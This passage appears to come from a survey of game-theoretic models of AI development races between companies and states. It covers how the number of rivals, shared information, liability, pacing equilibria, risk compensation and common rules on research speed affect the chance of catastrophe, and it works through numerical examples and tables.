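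$$\left[1+\frac{n^2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/n}{m\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

If π is 0.1 and m is 30, this gives 42% for two players, 32% for five and 21% for ten. The decline is too steep because the formula ensures only that no player would gain from loosening its restrictions very slightly. With ten players at 21%, a player that loosened its restrictions by 5% would more than triple its chance of winning and be better off. Polborn also gives an exact condition that covers changes of any size. Under that condition, the figures are 42% for two players, 38% for five and 34% for ten, so two players are still the worst case, but by a smaller margin.

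The main difference from the budget example is that in Polborn's model a racer's careless work can cause a disaster whoever wins the contest, whereas in the budget example, as in the basic model, it does so only if that racer wins. Adding players therefore hardly reduces the harm a racer risks by being careless, but it does reduce what the racer stands to gain, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

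Which of these results applies depends on whether the first AGI ends the race. If it does, the losers' unfinished systems do little harm, and splitting development among more rivals is dangerous. If several companies release comparable systems within months of one another, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth. Even then, his model doesn't show that competition is safe, because in it a single developer would choose tighter restrictions than any group of competitors.

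### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

In ordinary product markets, a company can often withdraw a bad product and try again. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system in either of two periods. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can test its system privately first. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its system is safe and its rival enters later.

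For a numerical case, suppose a safe system earns 100 in each period if one firm has the whole market. Each firm's system has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one to the whole market costs 500 in liability. Tests during the first period detect every unsafe system, and both periods count equally. A firm's average payoffs are then:

| First firm's later market share | Both wait | Early alone | Both early | Wait alone | Resulting game |
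|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 34 | 38 | 42 | Waiting is dominant |
| 75% | 48 | 44 | 38 | 32 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 48 | 54 | 38 | 22 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Both firms would do best to wait, but a large enough advantage from going first makes them release untested systems. In the middle row, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

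Similar technologies make such a race more likely. If the two systems tend to be either both safe or both unsafe, a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a safe rival later, so the larger market share it gets by going first is worth more. With a later share of 80%, the game is a stag hunt when the risks are independent but a prisoner's dilemma when their correlation is 0.5. This matters in practice because many AI products are built on the same few models.

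Similar technology can also make firms wait too long. Suppose two firms have identical technology that is 60% likely to be safe, and no test can tell them more. An unsafe release to the whole market costs 250, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the later market. That firm expects to lose 40 in the first period and gain 36 in the second, a net loss of 4. A firm that waits learns from its rival's release and expects to gain 24. So neither goes first, although their combined expected gain would be 20 if one did. Waiting lowers their expected profits but may improve safety. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, when the harm from an unsafe system is large, it is usually best for society if both firms wait.

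Liability solves only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues find that a monopoly's liability should equal the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. If the benefit equals the profit and an unsafe release does 1,000 of harm, the firm should pay 500. The firms in the table already face this liability but may still race. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the advantages of going first and making systems less similar, or regulating releases directly if governments have too little influence over those two factors.

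### When customers notice failures

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at companies that build products on a shared model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency bears the fines or lost reputation from its own chatbot's failures, so it has a reason to train the chatbot to make fewer of them.

Competition gives each firm a stronger reason to invest in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. A safer chatbot reduces an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others, but that shift in business is not a gain for the industry. Tsoy's formulas can be used to compare the firms' choices with the industry's best level when products are fairly similar (a substitutability of 0.8, where 1 would make them identical) and accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety data. If the amount of data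 per firm that maximises the profit of a two-firm industry is set at 100, two competing firms each choose 129. With five firms, the industry's best level falls to 54 each, but each firm chooses 103.

Competition makes firms invest more in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, but each firm in a five-firm market invests less than each firm in a two-firm market. With five firms, each earns less profit, and each safety improvement protects less business. The claim that "competition increases safety" could therefore be true of the first comparison and false of the second.

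The supplier of the shared model may invest too little in safety, because its work helps every customer but bargaining lets it collect only part of the benefit. The customers would be willing to pay for more safety if they acted together, but each bargains separately. The investment becomes more worthwhile as the number of customers grows, so adding firms can first lower overall safety and later raise it. Tsoy finds that minimum standards and fines increase investment, though overly strict standards could drive the supplier out of the market. A subsidy for the supplier could address the bargaining problem, but it would need funding.

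Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so these results don't contradict the finding that fragmentation makes a race to AGI more dangerous. Trout makes a similar distinction for AI companies. Competition should lead them to prevent many kinds of accident, because customers pay partly for reliability, but Trout argues that they neglect research on catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities.

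A company that sells a faulty chatbot loses customers to its rivals and can improve the next version. If it causes a disaster that ends the market, no customers are left to punish it, and careful rivals suffer too. The same company can face both situations at once, so a modeller should set the number of rivals with a particular harm in mind. More competition may reduce false legal advice but increase the risk of losing control of AGI.

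### What changes for states

States racing to AGI are closer to the single-prize case than to the chatbot market, and there are few of them. Root, for example, models the race with the United States and China as the two main players. No regulator can merge states or limit how many enter the race.

States aren't necessarily below the critical number just because few of them are racing. In the budget example, a company got nothing when a rival won safely. A state might lose 100, as much as it would in a disaster, which would raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. With the same total resources, the chance of disaster between two such states is 31%, compared with 22% for two companies and 30% for twelve. Ten times the resources raise the states' chance to 33%, so more resources make disaster more likely, as they do in a crowded industry. When winning is worth 100 and disaster −100, this happens with two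 racers once enmity passes two thirds.

Making defeat less harmful can therefore reduce the danger in a race between two states, as mergers do among companies. In the example, if losing a race that ended safely did the loser no harm, the danger would fall by as much as 9 percentage points. More money for both national projects would increase the danger unless defeat became less harmful first.

Polborn's model is even less encouraging, because the danger is greatest with two rivals and depends on the more eager state. He begins with the wartime race for the atomic bomb, when some physicists feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any such risk. In the model, that view means winning is worth nothing compared with a catastrophe. Compton later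 decided to go ahead if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million.

Polborn considers that precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists' model was right. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb got its power wrong by a factor of 2.5. A state that sets a strict limit on risk can still take a large risk if its estimate is wrong, regardless of how many rivals it has.

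### Weighing mergers between companies

In the budget example, merging six companies into two reduces the chance of disaster from 28% to 22%, and merging them into one reduces it to 14%. A monopoly is still dangerous because it is impatient for the prize and counts only its own losses. But in Polborn's example, reducing the number of players from ten to two raises the chance of catastrophe from 34% to 42%. The case for a partial merger therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster.

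Having fewer companies also makes everyone more dependent on each one. Choi and colleagues cite the international AI safety report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that a few dominant systems could become single points of failure. A flaw in one could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at the same time. A successful merger might also give one company a decisive advantage, and Trout cites a warning that such a company could turn economic dominance into political control.

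Mergers can also change what the racers want. Suppose three of the six companies are American and three are Chinese, and each government merges its three into one national project. If the two projects behave like companies, the danger falls to 22%. If the governments consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the danger rises above its pre-merger level, to 31%. In this example, the mergers reduce the danger only if enmity is below about 0.83.

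Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and they list commitment devices and limits on resources alongside it. A binding promise to spend more on safety keeps the companies separate, so it avoids the single point of failure that a merger would create. A government can also relax such a promise more easily than it can break up a merged company.

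## Setting the capability gap and what rivals know about it

A merger or a new entrant also changes the gap between racers. In the basic model, the racer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. The model's conclusion that sharing information can be dangerous depends partly on that rule.

### How surely a lead wins

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the basic model's capabilities, safety levels and payoffs, but add luck. Two states race, and each one's performance is its capability minus its safety level. The difference form of the contest success function, with decisiveness m, converts the gap in their performance into state A's chance of winning. If A leads by 0.1, its chance is 52% when m is 1, 62% when m is 5, 73% when m is 10 and 88% when m is 20. Roussel and colleagues use an m of 10 in their example with two equal states.

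Decisiveness is hard to measure. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) expect a more decisive race if progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, and a less decisive one if researchers still have to find the right algorithm. Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to speed it up.

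To see what luck does to safety, take two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth es, as in the basic model. The cost is ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

$$s = \frac{2}{me}$$

or full safety if that is more. In the basic model, equally matched rivals take no care at all. With an enmity of 1 and an m of 5, they choose a safety level of 0.4.

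The same method gives the chance of disaster for unequal states. These figures are for an enmity of 1 and public information:

| Decisiveness (m) | No capability gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 59% | 47% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| No luck | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Luck reduces the danger most when the race is close. When the gap is wide, a little luck makes the race more dangerous than no luck, because the laggard sometimes wins. When m is 20 and the gap is 0.5, the laggard wins 11% of the time with a safety level of only 0.06.

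None of this requires the racers to be states. Emery and colleagues' draft uses the same equations for "agents (firms or states)".

### Does openness make the race safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare no information, private information and public information in the basic model. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, they find that private information is the most dangerous when m is below about 6, and public information is the most dangerous when m is higher. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

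They attribute the switch to who takes the risks. Under public information, the danger comes from close races. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety wins fewer races, so close rivals quickly become more careful. Under private information, neither state can tell when the race is lopsided. A weak state still hopes its rival is weaker, and a strong one cannot be sure it is ahead, so both are slower to add safety.

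The explanation is plausible, but the private-information formula behind it does not match the model's payoffs. The formula calculates a state's chance of winning from the gap in capability, whereas in the model that chance depends on the gap in performance. Performance gaps are smaller because more capable states use some of their advantage to increase safety. For example, when μ is 1, enmity is 1 and m is 5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.37 for a state with a capability of 0.5. If its rival followed the formula, that state would do better with a safety level of about 0.43.

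The table compares the formula with a numerical solution in which neither state could gain by changing its safety level:

| Chance of disaster | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Private information, published formula | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Private information, solved numerically | 47% | 60% | 67% |
| Public information | 52% | 66% | 67% |

The published formula reproduces the switch, with public information safer at 5 and more dangerous at 10. In the numerical solution, private information is safer at both. Luck still lowers the risk in every row, so the basic model overstates the danger of openness when research is uncertain, but low decisiveness does not guarantee that openness is the safer choice.

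In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

The historical evidence is also mixed. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented this race. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain most of the build-up.

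South Africa's nuclear programme fits their account better. The country kept its work secret, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals.

Companies can also be in any of the three information cases. They publish test results for the systems they release, but their internal systems may be further ahead, as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes. A company that knows only its rivals' public products may therefore misjudge the gap, even when everyone seems open.

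### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far, only the winner's safety level has mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's matter. If state i wins, the chance of avoiding a disaster becomes

$$\hat{s}_i = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)s_j$$

where γ is the winner's share of responsibility for safety, from 0.5 to 1. When neither state knows its capability, both multiply their usual safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), before the cap at full safety.

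For two states with μ and enmity at 1 and m at 5, equal responsibility lowers the safety level from 0.69 to 0.34 and raises the chance of disaster from 31% to 66%. At an enmity of 0.5, the same states would remain fully safe.

Enmity matters so much here because half of each state's care now helps only if its rival wins. A state that sees its rival as a bitter enemy gets nothing from that outcome, so it has less reason to be careful. When states know their own capabilities, the loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful state, so giving its choices more weight adds to the danger.

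Enmity below 1 partly offsets this by making weak states more careful, because their safety matters to them even when they lose. Moderately strong states can then become the riskiest. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers should in this case pay less attention to weak competitors and more to strong ones.

This result depends on the technology and not on who the racers are, so it applies to companies as well as states.

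### Racers that fear disaster differently

The extension on regime type seems specific to states. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more averse to disaster than autocracies, citing research that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. They find that races are safer when states are, on average, more averse to disaster, and that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

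One example has two equally capable states, public information and m = 5. The autocracy's enmity is 1, and the democracy's is 0.5 because it fears disaster more.

| | Democracy's safety level | Autocracy's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.80 | – | 20% |
| One of each | 0.58 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Two autocracies | – | 0.40 | 60% |

In the mixed race, the autocracy takes more care than it would against another autocracy because it is more likely to win and so has more to lose from an unsafe system.

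This result applies to political systems only if enmity depends on regime type, which is an assumption. The model would give the same numbers for a company with a large existing business and a startup protected by limited liability if their enmities were 0.5 and 1. Evidence about casualties in war supports the assumption only weakly, because a government that protects its soldiers might still accept a small risk to everyone in exchange for lasting military superiority.

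### When a laggard gambles

In all of these examples, a racer must give up speed to be safer, and it cannot become safer by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), waiting can make a racer safer. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state with more knowledge can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, and at level 3 there is no risk of disaster.

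Each state gets 0 if it wins, −e if its rival wins and −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues look for the safest equilibrium, so their results show how dangerous the race is even when the states coordinate well.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In each period, the leader's well-understood version has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard's version is equally powerful but poorly understood, so it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The two disaster risks come from one of the draft's own illustrations. If knowledge grows too slowly to matter and the leader keeps deploying, the race ends as follows:

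| | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard waits | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Laggard deploys | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Laggard has caught up and both deploy | 46% | 46% | 7% |

If enmity is 0.9, losing is almost as bad for the laggard as a disaster. The laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying gives it an 11% chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.10, and a 36% chance of disaster instead of defeat, which lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.04, so it deploys. The laggard deploys whenever enmity is above about 0.77 and waits when enmity is below that.

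A less capable laggard is less tempted to gamble. If each version were 2 percentage points less likely to win, the laggard would have only a 1% chance of winning per period and would gamble only if enmity exceeded 0.91. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a close race is safer than an uneven one if the laggard is both hostile and capable. If the laggard is not hostile enough to gamble, or is too far behind, the danger tends to rise when it catches up because it then starts to deploy as well.

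Stafford and colleagues' results differ from those of Emery-Xu and colleagues because the two models treat catching up differently. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, catching up brings rivals closer without making anyone's technology safer, so both cut more corners. A laggard that catches up in Stafford and colleagues' model can achieve the same performance with much less risk. A modeller has to decide which assumption is more realistic before recommending that anyone narrow the gap.

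A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. Because a disaster would hurt both, the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes one. This motive disappears in the draft's extension to private harm, where an accident hurts only the racer that causes it. The main results still hold there, so they can also apply to companies whose accidents ruin only themselves. They also hold with three or more racers. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

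### How safer technology can raise the risk

Making a dangerous system safer may persuade a racer to use it. Stafford and colleagues show that this effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the direct benefit of the improvement.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period. The outcome depends on the full risk, which is the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most powerful AI it can build.

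1. If the full risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker and safer version.
2. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, but the states deploy their most powerful versions if they draw level.
3. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.

Suppose safety research lowers the full risk from 21% to 16%. With the draft's other values, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. It rises because both states deploy immediately at 16%, whereas at 21% one state will probably learn how to deploy safely before anything goes wrong. Even lowering the full risk to 5% would leave the chance of disaster slightly higher than at 21%.

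Safety research is more likely to help bitter rivals, because they already deploy risky systems. Once racers are using their most powerful systems regardless of the risk, any further safety improvement makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until it has become a large one, or work on safer versions of less powerful technologies. Their example is autonomous weapons, where partial safety improvements might convince governments to deploy weapons that could still kill civilians or escalate a crisis.

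Companies could respond in the same way. A modest improvement in the reliability of AI agents might lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have kept in testing. Unlike rival states, though, companies are subject to a government that could require further tests before release.

### Would a trailing company gamble too?

A trailing company can close its AI project, license a better system from the leader or sell itself, but neither model allows these options. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix who takes part in the race and note that most states never started a nuclear weapons programme. Stafford and colleagues also leave out laggards that give up. They expect corner-cutting to be greatest around the point where a laggard is about to drop out.

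Licensing can make a reckless laggard careful by reducing how much it would lose if it were beaten. If a losing company could still earn half the value of winning by selling products built on the leader's system, its enmity would be at most 0.5, well below the 0.77 at which it would gamble in the earlier example.

A sale could also benefit both companies. If the laggard's enmity is again 0.9 and the leader's is the same, then on a scale where winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the laggard loses about 0.06 by not deploying and the leader gains about 0.45. The leader could pay several times the laggard's loss and still benefit, and the chance of disaster would fall from 43% to 7%.

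Rival states would find this bargain much harder to keep. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that a state could take a single large payment and carry on racing. Regular payments would not solve the problem, because the leader would stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to be a threat. A company that sells its AI business, by contrast, hands over its staff, computers and models under a contract enforceable in court.

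Stafford and Trager propose that the leading state keep sharing some of its discoveries while the laggard refrains from its own research. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The laggard keeps enough knowledge to make its threat to resume the race credible, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

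The size of the gap determines whether this exchange is possible. In one of the high-stakes examples, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake the leader, and a laggard three or more behind poses too little threat for the leader to share anything.

Companies cannot always leave the race easily, either. Competition authorities may block a sale to the leader, and a government may refuse to let a foreign rival buy a company it considers strategically important. Founders may also refuse to sell. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models two firms that can stop for good, finds that holding out for a rival to stop first is worth little if each firm quickly notices when the other has stopped.

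A company close to bankruptcy may be the most dangerous laggard. If it will be worthless unless it wins, its enmity is 1, so in the earlier example it would deploy the risky system, as a hostile state would. A well-funded company that could return to a profitable older business would have more to lose, provided a disaster would destroy that business too. Whether a trailing company behaves like a trailing state therefore depends on what it could get by leaving the race and whether it would be allowed to leave.

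## Letting the racers change speed over time

A company that cannot or will not leave a race can still slow down, but most of the models so far let each racer choose only once. Two models from 2026 make speed the main choice. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms would keep each other to a safe speed without a regulator. Gan calculates, for one scenario, how much faster three companies go than they would under a common rule.

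### A safety threshold that rises

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so ten periods at full speed add 10 units. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per period given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

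Racing means developing at speed 1, pausing means developing at speed 0, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because a system already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Let α be 0.10, β be 0.06 and g be 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4% a period. If both pace, profits grow by 2%. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ above the threshold, joint pacing (P) and joint racing (R) are worth the following multiples of a firm's current profit:

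$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2% a period in the example. This comparison does not establish that either firm would keep to the better outcome.

### When pacing holds

To answer that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold. They examine two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, firms that are level on the threshold pace, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to let it. With a constant hazard, there are three regions:

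- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has level firms pacing forever.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff equals the one in the comparison of values. A firm that races from a level start can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing, because its rival can't overtake it or make the race more dangerous. If that payoff exceeds the payoff from pacing, a promise to pace cannot last.

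The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader is on the threshold and its rival always races. By slowing from 1 to g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids a hazard of λ. Because the rival doesn't slow in return, the leader in the example gains from slowing only if the hazard is above 5%. If the rival slowed too, each firm would give up only 2%.

With a discount rate of 5%, the example gives:

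| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Chance of disaster within 20 periods if both race | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 50 | 18% | Racing |
| 3% | 33 | 25 | 45% | Both |
| 6% | 33 | 14 | 70% | Pacing |

At a hazard of 3%, each firm would be a third better off if both paced. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. As in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

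As in the earlier example of risk compensation, a safer technology could lead to more disasters. Firms that pace at a hazard of 3% run no risk. If a technical advance cut the hazard to 1%, they would have a reason to race, and a disaster would eventually be certain. Faster safety work does not have this drawback. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8% and 2%, and a hazard of 3% would support only pacing.

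Hazards that grow with distance above the threshold weaken this remedy. To analyze them, Fudenberg and Koh find the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same and compare it with the two cutoffs. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development. More patient firms are also more likely to pace in this case, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

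Waiting too long can rule pacing out. Suppose the firms in the 3% row have already raced past the threshold together. To return to it, they would have to pause while safety caught up, earning no growth and still facing the hazard. In the example, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 6.4 periods. After roughly 6.4 periods of racing, the firms would therefore keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

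Firms can also base their speed on a rival's past behavior. Fudenberg and Koh show that if both firms threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing, the threat sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat must also be believable, which requires a hazard no higher than the upper cutoff.

But cooperation between firms is not always safe. If r + λ is below α, as it is in the 3% row, another equilibrium gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. In it, the firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will follow. An agreement designed to maximise companies' profits could therefore endanger everyone else.

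### Progress that rivals cannot see

A threat to race works only if a firm can tell that its rival has cheated. Because companies' internal systems may be ahead of their public ones, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L periods between developing a capability and deploying it. Before deployment, the capability earns nothing, endangers nobody and stays hidden from the rival.

A firm that secretly races builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. In the example, a lag of 10 periods gives a lead of 5 units. If the rival then races forever, it never closes the gap, and the cheat's profits stay 35% higher than if the rival had kept up.

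Pacing survives longer lags when the hazard is higher. In the example, the longest lag it survives is just under 6 periods at a hazard of 2.5%, about 12 at 3% and about 29 at 4%. At 5% or more, pacing survives any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for a firm that nobody catches in time. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

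Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm could do this by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside it. This would shorten the lag without requiring the firm to release anything.

Their assumption that internal systems are harmless is optimistic. The METR report they cite on internal capabilities assesses the risks from AI agents that companies use themselves. If those risks are large, the cheat has less reason to race in secret, but its rival also faces the danger, before learning that anything has changed.

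*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, models two firms that can never restart development once they stop. In the model, the danger comes from developing AI rather than from having it, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development always ends at or before a fixed level of capability. If each firm finds out slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

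In the paper's numerical example, news would have to take more than 15 periods on average, although racing brings a disaster after one period on average. Slow news alone is therefore unlikely to keep these firms racing. It matters much more when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop whatever happened. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other would ever stop:

- If news takes three periods on average, two firms that are willing to stop can do so together at once, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
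- If news takes one period, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.
- If news takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A small improvement in monitoring could therefore cause an agreement to fail, even though a large improvement would save it. The example assumes a very high hazard and very low trust, so its figures don't indicate how quickly real companies would need to learn that a rival had stopped.

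### Why three companies take 18 months instead of 69

Gan's company model expresses a race in months and probabilities. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps that share fixed until the end. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

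Delay reduces the danger because safety research continues. In Gan's scenario, a year's delay cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. But a slower company also spends longer with each dangerous system. Hazards add up over the race, and a total hazard of H gives a disaster probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would allow only 0.06%, and the same development would take 69 months. Development would still finish under this rule because computing power doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than three times as much as 50% was at the start.

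Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer an extra month of delay must make the race before a company accepts it. With n companies, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of everything at stake, and a contest sensitivity κ, the required cut in total hazard is

$$nr + \kappa(n-1)\pi$$

With three companies, this comes to about 0.083 a month:

- 0.0025 comes from impatience. Under a common rule, this is the only reason to hurry.
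- 0.005 comes from the harm to others that each company ignores.
- 0.075 comes from the contest. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to take the prize from its rivals.

Gan's value of κ implies that a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. He assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research and chooses the κ that makes this an equilibrium, rather than measuring it. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed impatience and harm to others cannot explain.

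### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

In this scenario, the chance of disaster is 75% in a race and 6% under the common rule. How much of that 69-point gap is due to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each company already counts all the harm from its own research, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, which closes 39% of the gap.

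| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

Neither order is more correct, because each force strengthens the other. Competition for the prize causes nine tenths of the danger only in the top left cell. In the less dangerous scenario, harm to others explains more than half of the gap on average.

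### Adding companies, and restraining one

Adding companies makes the race faster and more dangerous in Gan's main version. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into research, finish in 28 months and have a 53% chance of disaster. Four or five companies put in the maximum of 95%, finish in under 15 months and have an 81% chance of disaster.

In this version, each new company brings its own computing power, unlike in the earlier budget example of fragmentation. The same total hazard is also divided among more companies, so each one takes less of it into account. If each company instead brings its own fixed hazard, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five companies.

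One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance if all three adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the lone company achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down a little too, but they might not if the prize were different. Gan finds that when one of n companies slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times a company's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. With three companies the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes. With five it is 15, so one company's restraint is more likely to make the others speed up.

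Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail, while Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sometimes pace without outside enforcement. The results differ largely because companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole race, so they cannot punish one that breaks the pledge.

Under Gan's formulas, if a company's existing business is worth 1 and the prize 3, keeping to the common rule is worth about 1.59 to each company. A company that secretly went back to a 50% share would expect 2.24 if its rivals never reacted. If all three raced from the start, each would expect only 0.48. A rapid response could therefore deter cheating, but a rival that noticed only after several years could threaten little further loss.

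### Publishing every finding

Complete openness would also slow the companies to the speed of the common rule. Gan imagines that each company publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, which eliminates the contest.

Openness also removes the problem of harm to others. When companies work separately, a company's extra research speeds up its own arrival by the full amount and adds a third as much to the industry's total hazard. With a shared frontier, the research adds the same hazard but speeds up the company's arrival by only a third as much as before. Each company then weighs benefit against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

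In practice, publication would fall short of this. A company that delays publishing gets a head start, and one that keeps some research secret has a reason to race again. Publishing findings also differs from revealing how capable an internal system is. For example, an outside evaluator could tell rivals that a company had sped up without telling them how.

More safety work reduces the risk less without a common rule. If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety, each would raise its research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 54%. With the same safety work under a common rule, the chance would be 4%. Gan uses this result to argue that audits, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, can reduce risk but will not slow the race.

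### How far the figures can be trusted

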